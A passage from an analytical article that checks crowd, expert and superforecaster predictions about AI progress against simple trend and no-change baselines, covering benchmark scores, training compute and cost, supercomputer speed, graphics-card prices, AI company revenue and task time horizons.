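| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
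| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The results on MATH and MMLU were outside the crowd's 90% intervals. Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had separately hired the forecasting group Samotsvety to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

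The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened and 50.3% when the question was due. A no-change forecast would have missed by 43.4 points, and the crowd beat it with a relative error of 0.87. But Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the question was due. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, Minerva raised the record from about 7%. If the paper had come out one day later, a no-change forecast would have been nearly perfect and the crowd would have been almost six points too high.

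A growth rate needs at least two comparable scores from different dates. The benchmark was new and had one score, so a trend baseline could only forecast no change. For the following years, the crowd forecast scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, implying that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double each year and rise about 15-fold over the four years. The odds actually rose almost 14-fold in the first year.

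An analyst could have borrowed a growth rate from another benchmark. Scores on LAMBADA, a language test, rose from 7.3% in its first paper to 49% within a year, a 12-fold rise in the odds. Applying that rate to MATH gives a forecast of 47% for 2022, close to the actual score. But a reader of Steinhardt's results brought up LAMBADA after the MATH score was known, and many other benchmarks did not improve in their first year. A fair version would use the typical first-year growth of many benchmarks, chosen before the outcome was known. Its main benefit might be a wider forecast distribution, since a benchmark with one score and few attempts behind it could take anywhere from a month to a decade to improve substantially.

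The crowd's longer-range forecasts were also far too low, though much closer than a forecast of no change. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) records a best score of 94.8% by the start of 2025. Hypermind's forecast of 52% for June 2025 was therefore at least 43 points too low, while a no-change forecast from 2021 would have been at least 88 points too low.

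On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt published personal forecasts for June 2023, and Metaculus had a crowd forecast for the same month. The Hypermind questions for that month stayed open until 14 August. The record scores at the time were 50.3% on MATH and 67.5% on MMLU, and the June 2023 outcomes were 69.6% and 86.4%.

On MATH, forecasters now had two scores, but a trend line through them was far off. Repeating the previous year's growth on the logit scale gives about 93%, which is 24 points too high. Assuming no change gives a score 19 points too low. Steinhardt's forecast was only slightly too high, with the outcome at its 41st percentile, and the Metaculus forecast was similar but a little higher. Both therefore very probably beat both baselines. Steinhardt had looked at past trends but also used information that the trend line lacked, by estimating the gains from particular improvements such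 as training on more data and better methods of getting models to reason in steps.

On MMLU, Hypermind's July 2022 median was 72.5%, which was 13.9 points below the actual result of 86.4%. A forecast of no change would have missed by 18.9 points. A logit trend would have done better than Hypermind. This holds even without the exact 2021 record, which was presumably no higher than the 57.1% forecast for 2022, since forecasters would not have expected a record to fall. The odds therefore grew by at least 56% in the year to June 2022. Another year of the same growth gives at least 76%, and any forecast between 76% and 100% is closer to 86.4% than Hypermind's was.

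Steinhardt said at the time that Hypermind's forecast looked too low, estimating that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would have produced 74.2%. That was more than Hypermind expected after another year of research. The outcome was far outside Hypermind's distribution but at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's, and Metaculus's forecast was slightly closer than Steinhardt's. Whether Metaculus also beat the trend depends on the 2021 record, because a steeper trend could have matched the outcome almost exactly.

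Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and the personal forecasts first, followed by the AI experts, the superforecasters from the 2022 existential risk tournament, and Hypermind. The superforecasters' place was provisional because their forecasts were for 2024. Their early forecasts for MATH had a 95th percentile of 55%, apparently because many of them had not heard of Minerva, which had already scored 50.3%. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks, but it shows how much the choice of crowd can matter. Two crowds tried to predict the same MMLU score in the same summer, and only Hypermind's forecast clearly lost to a trend line.

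## Did crowds beat the trend on training compute and hardware?

In two tournaments, Metaculus asked about the size of the largest AI training run. The crowd's forecasts from early 2021 beat every trend line available at the time. Its late-2022 forecasts for 2025 were about 8 to 17 times too low, while extrapolating one of two growth rates published earlier in 2022 would have come within a factor of 1.5.

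A log-linear trend for compute needs only a starting value and a doubling time. Estimates of the doubling time published between 2018 and 2022 range from 3.4 to 10 months. Over three years, compute would grow 1,500-fold at the fastest of these rates and 12-fold at the slowest. The errors below are ratios, which rank forecasts in the same order as log error.

### The forecasts from early 2021

Forecasters in the Open Philanthropy tournament predicted how much compute the largest training run would have used by 14 January 2022 and by 14 February 2023. They answered in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations (FLOP). OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in May 2020, held the record with about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

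The crowd's median forecasts were 16,229 and 57,278 petaFLOPS-days. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* gives outcomes of about 13,500 and 31,700, and the tournament's public spreadsheet gives more exact values of 13,542 and 31,713. The medians were 1.2 and 1.8 times these exact values. Both outcomes fell between the crowd's lower quartile and its median.

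The spreadsheet has a mistake that makes the first forecast look worse than it was. It says the crowd put 12% of its probability below the January 2022 outcome of 13,542. But the crowd's lower quartile was 8,407, so it put at least 25% below that outcome. Interpolating between the quartile and the median gives about 43%. The same method gives 30% for February 2023, close to the spreadsheet's 29%.

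A forecaster in early 2021 could have drawn at least two trend lines. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Growth then slowed sharply. According to OpenAI's chart, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from October 2017, used roughly 1,900 petaFLOPS-days. GPT-3 used only about twice as much 31 months later, which implies a doubling time of about 33 months.

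In February 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute had doubled about every six months for notable AI systems since 2010, and about every ten months for the largest systems since late 2015.

The trend forecast is 3,640 × 2^(t/d), where t is the number of months since GPT-3's publication and d is the doubling time in months. t is 19.6 for the first date and 32.6 for the second.

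| Forecast | Published by early 2021? | Jan 2022 | Forecast ÷ outcome | Feb 2023 | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | yes | 3,640 | 0.27 | 3,640 | 0.11 |
| Doubling every 33 months | yes (from two known runs) | 5,500 | 0.41 | 7,200 | 0.23 |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | yes | 196,000 | 14.5 | 2.8 million | 88 |
| Crowd median | – | 16,229 | 1.20 | 57,278 | 1.81 |
| Doubling every 10 months | no | 14,100 | 1.04 | 34,800 | 1.10 |
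| Doubling every 6 months | no | 34,900 | 2.6 | 156,600 | 4.9 |

The crowd beat all three baselines available when it made its forecasts. Its log error was 14% of the no-change baseline's on the first question and 27% on the second. Extrapolating OpenAI's trend, the only published growth rate among the three, would have been far less accurate than assuming no change.

The ten-month trend was almost exactly right, but forecasters could not have used it, because it appeared a month after the first date and about ten months after forecasting closed on the second question. Sevilla and colleagues also fitted it to data running up to the start of 2022, which included some of the growth that forecasters were trying to predict. An analyst who scored the crowd against this trend would report a clear win for extrapolation, but would be relying on information that forecasters didn't have.

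A trend starting from GPT-3 would have beaten the crowd only with a doubling time between 9.1 and 12.0 months on the first question, and between 8.2 and 14.3 months on the second. The crowd's medians imply doubling times of 9.1 and 8.2 months. So the forecasters came close to the ten-month trend a year before anyone published it, even though the two best-known data points and OpenAI's estimate implied very different rates.

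Even the ten-month trend's success depends on the date from which growth is counted. The table counts from GPT-3's publication, which suits a growth rate fitted to release dates. Starting instead from the record as it stood when forecasting closed, in March and April 2021, leaves fewer months of growth to add. The ten-month trend then gives 7,280 and 16,700, both about 1.9 times too low, and does worse than the crowd on both questions. With the same later start, the six-month trend gives 11,600 and 46,200, beating the crowd narrowly on the first question and more comfortably on the second.

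The February 2023 result also depends on the question's exact date. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but released it on 14 March 2023, four weeks after that date. Outside estimates put its training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 230,000 petaFLOPS-days. If the question had counted GPT-4, the crowd's forecast would have been too low by a factor of 4 and the ten-month trend by a factor of nearly 7. The six-month trend would have been closest, too low by a factor of 1.5.

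### The forecasts from late 2022

In October 2022, Metaculus asked about the largest training run again, in a tournament based on the statistics site Our World in Data. The question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), covered several years, including 2023 and 2025. Metaculus collected forecasts from anyone on the site and, separately, from a group of nearly 20 paid professionals chosen from the top 2% of its forecasters by accuracy.

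The professionals' median for 2025 was reportedly 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the public's was 6.6 × 10²⁵. These numbers come from a forum comment that language models wrote, so they might contain copying errors. They fit the reasoning in Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data*, where forecasters expected compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years. The record at the time was 2.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, set by Minerva in June 2022. Doubling that every ten months gives 5.0 × 10²⁵ by the end of 2025, which is between the two medians.

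The largest known training run by the end of 2025 was xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The best candidate for the end of 2023 is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts it at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but labels the estimate "low-precision".

Sevilla and colleagues published both doubling times eight months before this question opened, so they are fair baselines. Every trend in the next table starts from Minerva.

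| Forecast | End of 2023 (FLOP) | Miss | End of 2025 (FLOP) | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 18 times too low | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 180 times too low |
| Professionals | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 times too low | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 17 times too low |
| Public | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 times too low | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.6 times too low |
| Doubling every 10 months | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.2 times too low | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.9 times too low |
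| Doubling every 6 months | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 times too low | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 times too low |
| Doubling every 3.4 months | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 times too high | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 29 times too high |
| Outcome | 5 × 10²⁵ | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Both crowds easily beat a forecast of no change but lost to the six-month trend in both years. The public beat the ten-month trend, while the professionals lost to it. The professionals had a more accurate record on other questions, but here they did worse than the public.

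Trend extrapolation did not clearly beat the forecasters. The two rates came from the same paper, and the ten-month rate looked like the right choice because it described the largest systems, which the question asked about, and had fitted the previous two and a half years almost perfectly. A careful analyst who had to choose one rate in October 2022 would probably have picked it and missed by a factor of ten. Many of the forecasters seem to have extrapolated the same trend, which would explain why their median was close to it.

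An analyst could have averaged the two growth rates, which gives a doubling time of 7.5 months. The average rate predicts 1.3 × 10²⁶ for 2025, which is 3.8 times too low but closer than either crowd's forecast. It also beats both crowds for 2023, though it beats the public only narrowly. Applied to the earlier tournament, starting from GPT-3's publication, the same rate gives predictions 1.6 and 2.3 times too high and loses to the crowd on both dates. So the crowd's win in the earlier tournament and the crowds' losses in the later one don't depend on picking the rate that most favors each result.

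Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Starting from Minerva, that rate gives 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the end of 2025, only 1.5 times the actual figure. But this trend, too, was known only in hindsight, so it makes extrapolation look easier than it was.

### How firm is the 2025 outcome?

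Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, so most recent figures are outside estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on AI companies to publish the compute used for each model, which they could do almost immediately. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative.

The 2025 record also depends on one company's decision to train an unusually large model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The public crowd and the six-month trend would have tied if the largest run had used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Claude Opus 4, and the trend wins at any larger value. The estimate for Grok 4 would have to be more than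 three times too high for the public to have beaten the trend, and even further off for the professionals to have done so.

### Why the result reversed

The growth rates the crowds expected changed much less than the actual growth rate. The next table shows the doubling time each median implies, measured from GPT-3 for the first two dates and from Minerva for the others.

| Date | Open crowd | Professionals | Actual |
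|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 9.1 months | – | 10.3 months |
| February 2023 | 8.2 months | – | 10.4 months |
| End of 2023 | 8.0 months | 14.4 months | 4.3 months |
| End of 2025 | 9.2 months | 12.3 months | 5.6 months |

In both tournaments, Metaculus's open crowd expected training compute to double every eight or nine months. That was slightly too fast for 2020 to early 2023 and much too slow for the following years. The ten-month trend also did well in the first period and badly in the second, because its rate is similar. The six-month trend did badly in the first period and well in the second, when growth happened to return to the average rate of the 2010s.

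Most of the acceleration came from spending. In its latest figures, Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute, although the periods don't match exactly. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the combined growth. Forecasters therefore mostly had to predict how much a few companies would spend.

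Growth may now have slowed again. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a New York Times estimate that OpenAI used nearly 10²⁷ calculations to train GPT-6 Astra. That is only twice Grok 4's total from about 15 months earlier. Starting from Grok 4, fivefold yearly growth would have reached 3.7 × 10²⁷ by October 2026, and the ten-month trend would have reached 1.4 × 10²⁷. The ten-month trend is again more accurate on the known figures, though another company may have trained a larger model without anyone publishing an estimate.

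The growth rate in the New York Times series also depends heavily on the first data point. The series starts with GPT-1 in 2018 and rises about 50-million-fold in eight years, which implies a doubling time of less than four months. GPT-1 was tiny compared with the largest systems of its day, so part of that growth was OpenAI catching up with the frontier. Using this rate to forecast the world's largest training run would repeat the error of OpenAI's 2018 trend.

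### The cost of training

Participants in the 2022 existential risk tournament forecast the cost of the largest training run directly. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with the figures Epoch AI put into a forecasting model in May 2023. For the end of 2024, the median forecast was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among the other participants, whom Hadshar groups together as experts.

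Epoch AI had already put the largest training run of 2023 at $60 million. It also estimated that GPT-4 cost around $50 million to train in 2022, so GPT-4 had probably exceeded the superforecasters' 2024 figure before the tournament ended, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known that. The experts started with much higher forecasts but lowered them after discussion with the other participants, which made the forecasts less accurate.

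A separate Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, gives a later cost of $178 million. The community's median forecast for that year was $128 million, with quartiles at $60 million and $214 million, so it was too low by a factor of only 1.4. If the two questions count costs in the same way, the superforecasters' figure for 2024 was too low by a factor of about five against that outcome, and the experts' by a factor of about three.

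Extrapolating the older trend would have produced a far worse forecast. Participants knew of a 2018 projection that the largest run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, which one team noted was more than the entire budget of even the biggest companies. The trend had also already failed, since staying on it would have required a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, and GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. The forecasters were right to reject the projection, which turned out to be over a thousand times too high, but they were wrong to expect very little growth.

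One team wrote that the largest runs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years. A no-change forecast of $10 million would have been 18 times too low, so both groups beat it. Epoch AI's 2023 model assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year. Applying those rates to $10 million from October 2022 gives $19 million to $42 million by the end of 2024, which is no better than the superforecasters' forecast. Starting instead from Epoch AI's figure of $60 million for 2023 gives $80 million to $115 million. Better data on what companies were already spending would have improved both the crowd and trend forecasts more than a better growth rate would have.

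The superforecasters' answers for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending would rise by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' imply 6% to 20%. At the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, costs double in under seven months, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling time of more than eight years. This comparison exaggerates how wrong participants were about the 2020s, because the implied rates are averages over a quarter of a century and some participants expected fast growth at first and a plateau later.

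One forecast from before the tournament anticipated the rise. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended past growth in compute and projected a $1 billion training run by 2025. Hadshar compared Cotra's projections with those from the tournament, whose spending forecasts were already inaccurate by 2023, although participants were forecasting later than Cotra and for an earlier date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that Cotra came close on the growth of both spending and compute per dollar. One success is weak evidence about such models in general, but participants could read this trend-based forecast in 2022, and some based their higher estimates on it.

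### Supercomputers and graphics cards

Forecasters made the opposite error about hardware. In the Open Philanthropy tournament, they predicted the combined speed of the machines on the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The latest list available when they answered, from November 2020, had a total of 2.43 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The total had been 0.42 exaFLOPS five years earlier, so it had grown by an average of 42% a year.

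| List | Crowd median | No change | 42% yearly growth | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.17 | 2.43 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| November 2021 | 3.95 | 2.43 | 3.45 | 3.04 |
| November 2022 | 5.42 | 2.43 | 4.90 | 4.86 |

The trend, calculated entirely from numbers that were public beforehand, beat the crowd on all three lists. A forecast of no change also beat the crowd for November 2021 and roughly tied with it for June. The crowd's forecast was 30% too high for November 2021, probably because many forecasters expected the first exascale machines to arrive sooner than they did. Its forecast for 2022 was only 11% too high, because the first of these machines, Frontier in the United States, had joined the list by then.

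A different window would have changed the result for the last date. The total had grown by only 9% in the half-year before November 2020. Continuing at that pace gives forecasts within 5% of the outcome for both 2021 lists, but 28% too low for 2022. The five-year window is the more natural choice because new machines join the list irregularly. But because the three questions overlap, the results are closer to one success for the trend than to three.

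Both the crowds and the trend overestimated the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2025 by more than a factor of two. In the Our World in Data tournament, the median forecast was reportedly 4.1 exaFLOPS among professionals and 4.5 among the public. One professional started from Frontier's 1.1 exaFLOPS in 2022 and multiplied by 1.53 a year, the average growth since 2011, which gives 3.9 after three years. El Capitan, which led the November 2025 list, reached 1.81. A forecast of no change from 2022 would have been closer, though too low by a factor of 1.6.

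In one tournament, the same forecasters greatly underestimated AI training runs and greatly overestimated supercomputers. One likely reason is that the TOP500 includes only machines whose owners submit a test result, and AI companies generally don't submit their largest data centers. A forecaster who correctly predicted the boom in AI computing could still have missed badly on the supercomputer question, because much of that spending didn't show up on the list.

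Forecasters made their largest hardware errors on graphics cards. In early 2021, they predicted how many points per dollar the best-value card would score on a standard graphics test. They expected 62.9 in June 2021 and 68.8 in January 2022, but the outcomes were 40.8 and 23.2. Their middle 50% range for June was only 61 to 66. Supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up card prices.

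No rule based on steady improvement could have done well. The lower end of the forecasters' range for June suggests that the value was about 61 when they answered. If so, a forecast of no change would have been 1.5 times too high for June and 2.6 times too high for January. The crowd's forecasts were 1.5 and 3.0 times too high. A trend of 35% a year, a long-run average that a professional cited in the later tournament, would have given forecasts 1.7 and 3.5 times too high. Assuming no change would therefore have beaten the trend, as Zarnowitz found at economic turning points.

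Chip prices have changed unevenly even without a shock of that kind. Epoch AI's average improvement of 49% a year since 2023 covers a period of almost no improvement, up to mid-2024, and then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. A trend fitted to the first period would have predicted hardly any of the later improvement.

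## Did crowds beat the baselines in 2025 and 2026?

In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the crowd's forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate than a forecast of no change and about as accurate as a trend forecast. Its revenue forecasts were far too low. Crowd forecasts for 2026 have also mostly been too low, and simple trends look more accurate on several of those questions, although some stay open until the end of December.

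### The 2025 survey

The table combines the results Epoch AI published. The survey was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so two benchmarks have clearly different records before and after the announcement. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 is the level of human experts. The last column covers only respondents who added a valid 80% interval.

| Question | Record before o3 | Record after o3 | Crowd median | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
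|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% of 149 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% of 146 |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% of 130 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% of 132 |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% of 111 |

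Four of the benchmarks use percentages, so their errors can be averaged. In the order of the table, the misses in percentage points are:

- Crowd: (7.1 + 20.0 + 12.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 10.1
- No change from the records after o3: (9.2 + 47.0 + 48.1 + 16.7) / 4 = 30.3

The crowd's error was a third of the baseline's. If the baseline uses only the records from before o3, which were all that the earliest respondents could know, its average error rises to 39.9 points, four times the crowd's. The crowd did even better on RE-Bench, where its forecast missed by 0.03 and a forecast of no change missed by 0.52.

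Across the five benchmark questions, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, so they were about as wide as they should have been. This is weak evidence of good calibration because everyone who answered a question was scored on the same outcome, which leaves only five independent results. Fewer than 40% of respondents gave a valid interval, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Epoch AI may also have calculated the OSWorld figure before it corrected the outcome for that benchmark.

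The no-change baseline clearly beat the crowd on one question. Survey participants forecast what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been about 0.4%, the crowd forecast 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. The crowd's error was 5.6 to 7.9 times the baseline's, depending on which months of 2024 are used for the starting value.

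The crowd was also unimpressive at forecasting OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. It gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. A no-change rule, which gives each increase a 0% chance, would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

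Respondents' broader views about AI made little difference to how accurately they forecast the benchmarks. The half who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse than the others, but the gap was well within what chance could produce.

AI Digest ran the 2026 survey with the AI Futures Project. The survey's questions cover the year to the end of December, so the crowd's forecasts do not have a final score yet.

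### Was the trend any better?

Pimpale and colleagues published their trend forecasts in February 2025, a few weeks after the survey closed. For January 2026, they projected 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, using the best publicly reported scores. The crowd forecast 88% and 62%. Both forecasts were too high for SWE-Bench Verified and too low for Cybench, but the trend was closer by 1 point on the first and 4 points on the second.

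The 87% forecast appears in the paper's abstract and results, but its list of contributions gives 85%, which would have been even closer. The paper also has lower forecasts of 54% and 55% for models in a simple scaffold. The survey asked for the best score that anyone achieved, so those are the wrong forecasts to compare with the crowd's. They would have missed by about 27 points each, making them much less accurate than the crowd's.

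The trend did much worse on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues projected 0.73 and missed by 0.40, while the crowd missed by 0.03. They had scores for only eight models, and METR, which supplied the scores, had made little effort to get the best performance out of each model. Their central estimate for reaching the human-expert score of 1 was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 before the end of 2025, within the interval but near its early end.

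Pimpale and colleagues had little evidence of how their method would perform over a whole year, because some of their test periods lasted only two months. Their narrow wins on two benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that the method is generally better than a crowd.

They made no forecast for FrontierMath or OSWorld. A logit trend fitted to FrontierMath's own history would have been useless. The record rose from 2% to 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release, a 15-fold increase in the odds of solving a problem. Extending that growth gives 83% after one more month and 99% after two.

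An alternative for the two benchmarks without a published trend is to borrow a growth rate from the others. From the December 2024 records, the forecasts imply that the odds would grow 3.6-fold in a year for Cybench and 4.1-fold for SWE-Bench Verified, so the next table assumes fourfold growth.

| Benchmark | Crowd | Trend | Outcome | Crowd's miss (points) | Trend's miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
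| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 56.5% (borrowed rate) | 72.6% | 12.6 | 16.1 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 55.8% (borrowed rate) | 40.7% | 0.7 | 15.1 |
| Average | | | | 10.1 | 13.3 |

The crowd was more accurate on average, but its lead comes entirely from FrontierMath. On the other three benchmarks, the crowd's misses add up to 39.7 points and the trend's to 38.2. The crowd's median on FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but it combined forecasts made before and after o3, which missed in opposite directions. Using only the later forecasts, which missed by about 10 points, raises the crowd's average miss across the four benchmarks to 12.4 points, less than a point better than the trend's.

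Someone could reasonably have borrowed a different growth rate. Counting from the SWE-Bench Verified record of 55% instead of 62.2% gives 5.5-fold growth. At that rate, the trend forecast for OSWorld is 64%, which beats the crowd, but the forecast for FrontierMath is 63%, which is even less accurate than before. The trend's average miss stays at about 13 points.

Extrapolating from o3 misled at least one specialist too. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer wrote that the FrontierMath record would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and considered 75% a reasonable forecast, which turned out to be 34 points too high. The reviewer had run simulations of benchmark progress on limited data and had also considered how many problems were at undergraduate, graduate and research level. The survey crowd had answered at least four months earlier and was almost exactly right.

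### Revenue

The crowd expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The crowd's error was 56% as large as the error from forecasting no change from $4.7 billion when measured in dollars, and 34% as large on a log scale.

Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year. Applying that growth to the survey's starting figure gives at most $14.1 billion, which is further from the outcome than the crowd's forecast was. But the OpenAI part of the starting figure was four months out of date, so it needed 16 months of growth rather than 12. Applying the same rates to the whole figure for 16 months gives $11.8 billion to $20.3 billion, and the crowd's median is close to the middle of that range. The crowd's forecast was therefore similar to a trend forecast, and both were too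 low because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during 2025.

An analyst who started from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have beaten the crowd by assuming more than 2.5-fold growth. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome, the lowest share for any numerical question.

Revenue grew even faster in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but that they had already reached $100 billion by July. Tripling the $30.4 billion from the end of 2025, which includes xAI, gives $91 billion, almost the same as the superforecasters' figure. Repeating the 4.8-fold growth of 2025 gives about $144 billion.

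The final figure for 2026 will probably be well above $100 billion. If growth continued at the pace of the first seven months, revenue would be about $230 billion in December. Todd forecast $225 billion for frontier AI companies as a whole, but thought in October that this might prove too high. If the final figure is above $117 billion, the rule that repeats the growth of 2025 will beat the superforecasters. If it is $144 billion, the superforecasters' error would be a little under half that of a no-change forecast.

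*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses humans, was meant to be aggressive but was still too low on this measure. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then.

### The expert panel on mathematics, coding and work

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has asked its forecasters about some of the same quantities since mid-2025. They seem to have been considerably more cautious than the AI Digest respondents.

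| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, by 2030 | experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | experts 14% | at least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2030 | experts 33% | at least 33% |
| Work that people do with AI assistance, end of 2025 | most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |

The record on FrontierMath passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of the experts expected the record to reach 90% by 2030. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

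When Todd joined in August 2025, the record score was at least 18.7%, which Epoch AI had measured for o3. If the odds grew fourfold a year from that score, the result would be 61% at the end of 2026, which is at least 33 points too low. Todd's forecast was at least 62 points too low, and most of the panel must have done worse. A forecast of no change would have missed by 75 points or a little less.

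The trend rule that overshot on FrontierMath in 2025 was much too slow in 2026. Starting from 40.7% at the end of 2025, fourfold growth in the odds gives 73% a year later, but the odds grew 23-fold in about nine months, taking the record to 94%. Some of the rise may have come from Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June, though these cannot explain most of it unless they made a large share of the problems solvable for the first time. The reviewer had suggested 75% for the end of 2025, and the record passed that level less than nine months later.

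LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

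The hard set had 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. According to a note under the institute's post, the best four models had each solved one problem when the panel received the question, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' median forecast was equivalent to solving two. With so few problems, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, but the question depends on the recorded score, which can only rise from 33%.

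A no-change forecast based on one solved problem would have missed by at least 26 points. The experts beat it, with a relative error of at least 0.72. Extrapolating fourfold growth in the odds gives 22%, which is closer to the result than the experts' median. Todd's personal forecast was 23%. Todd reports a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change from quarter to quarter. With that score, the experts' relative error would be 0.84, and the trend's lead over them would still be 8 points.

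The question about AI assistance at work shows how a poor starting figure can affect the comparison. The panel's organisers told respondents that generative AI assisted in 2% of US work hours, but the researchers behind that estimate later revised it to a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. The typical forecast for the end of 2025 was 4%, which was 1.7 points below the outcome. The panel clearly beat a forecast of no change from the original 2%, which missed by 3.7 points, but would have lost narrowly to a forecast of no change from the revised figure, which missed by 1.6.

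Some of the panel's questions have no trend baseline. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven, and according to Todd, AI seems to have solved another in September 2026. A rule that extends the past record of zero AI solutions would have given AI no chance, so if the solution holds up, the experts did much better than the rule. They would also have done better than the AI researchers in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites. The median date those researchers, more than 1,000 of them, gave for a solution to a problem of this kind was around 2054.

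### Time horizons

In its April and May 2026 survey, the panel forecast the length of tasks AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced this kind of measure and found that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

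METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR makes its estimates. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length, and the 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

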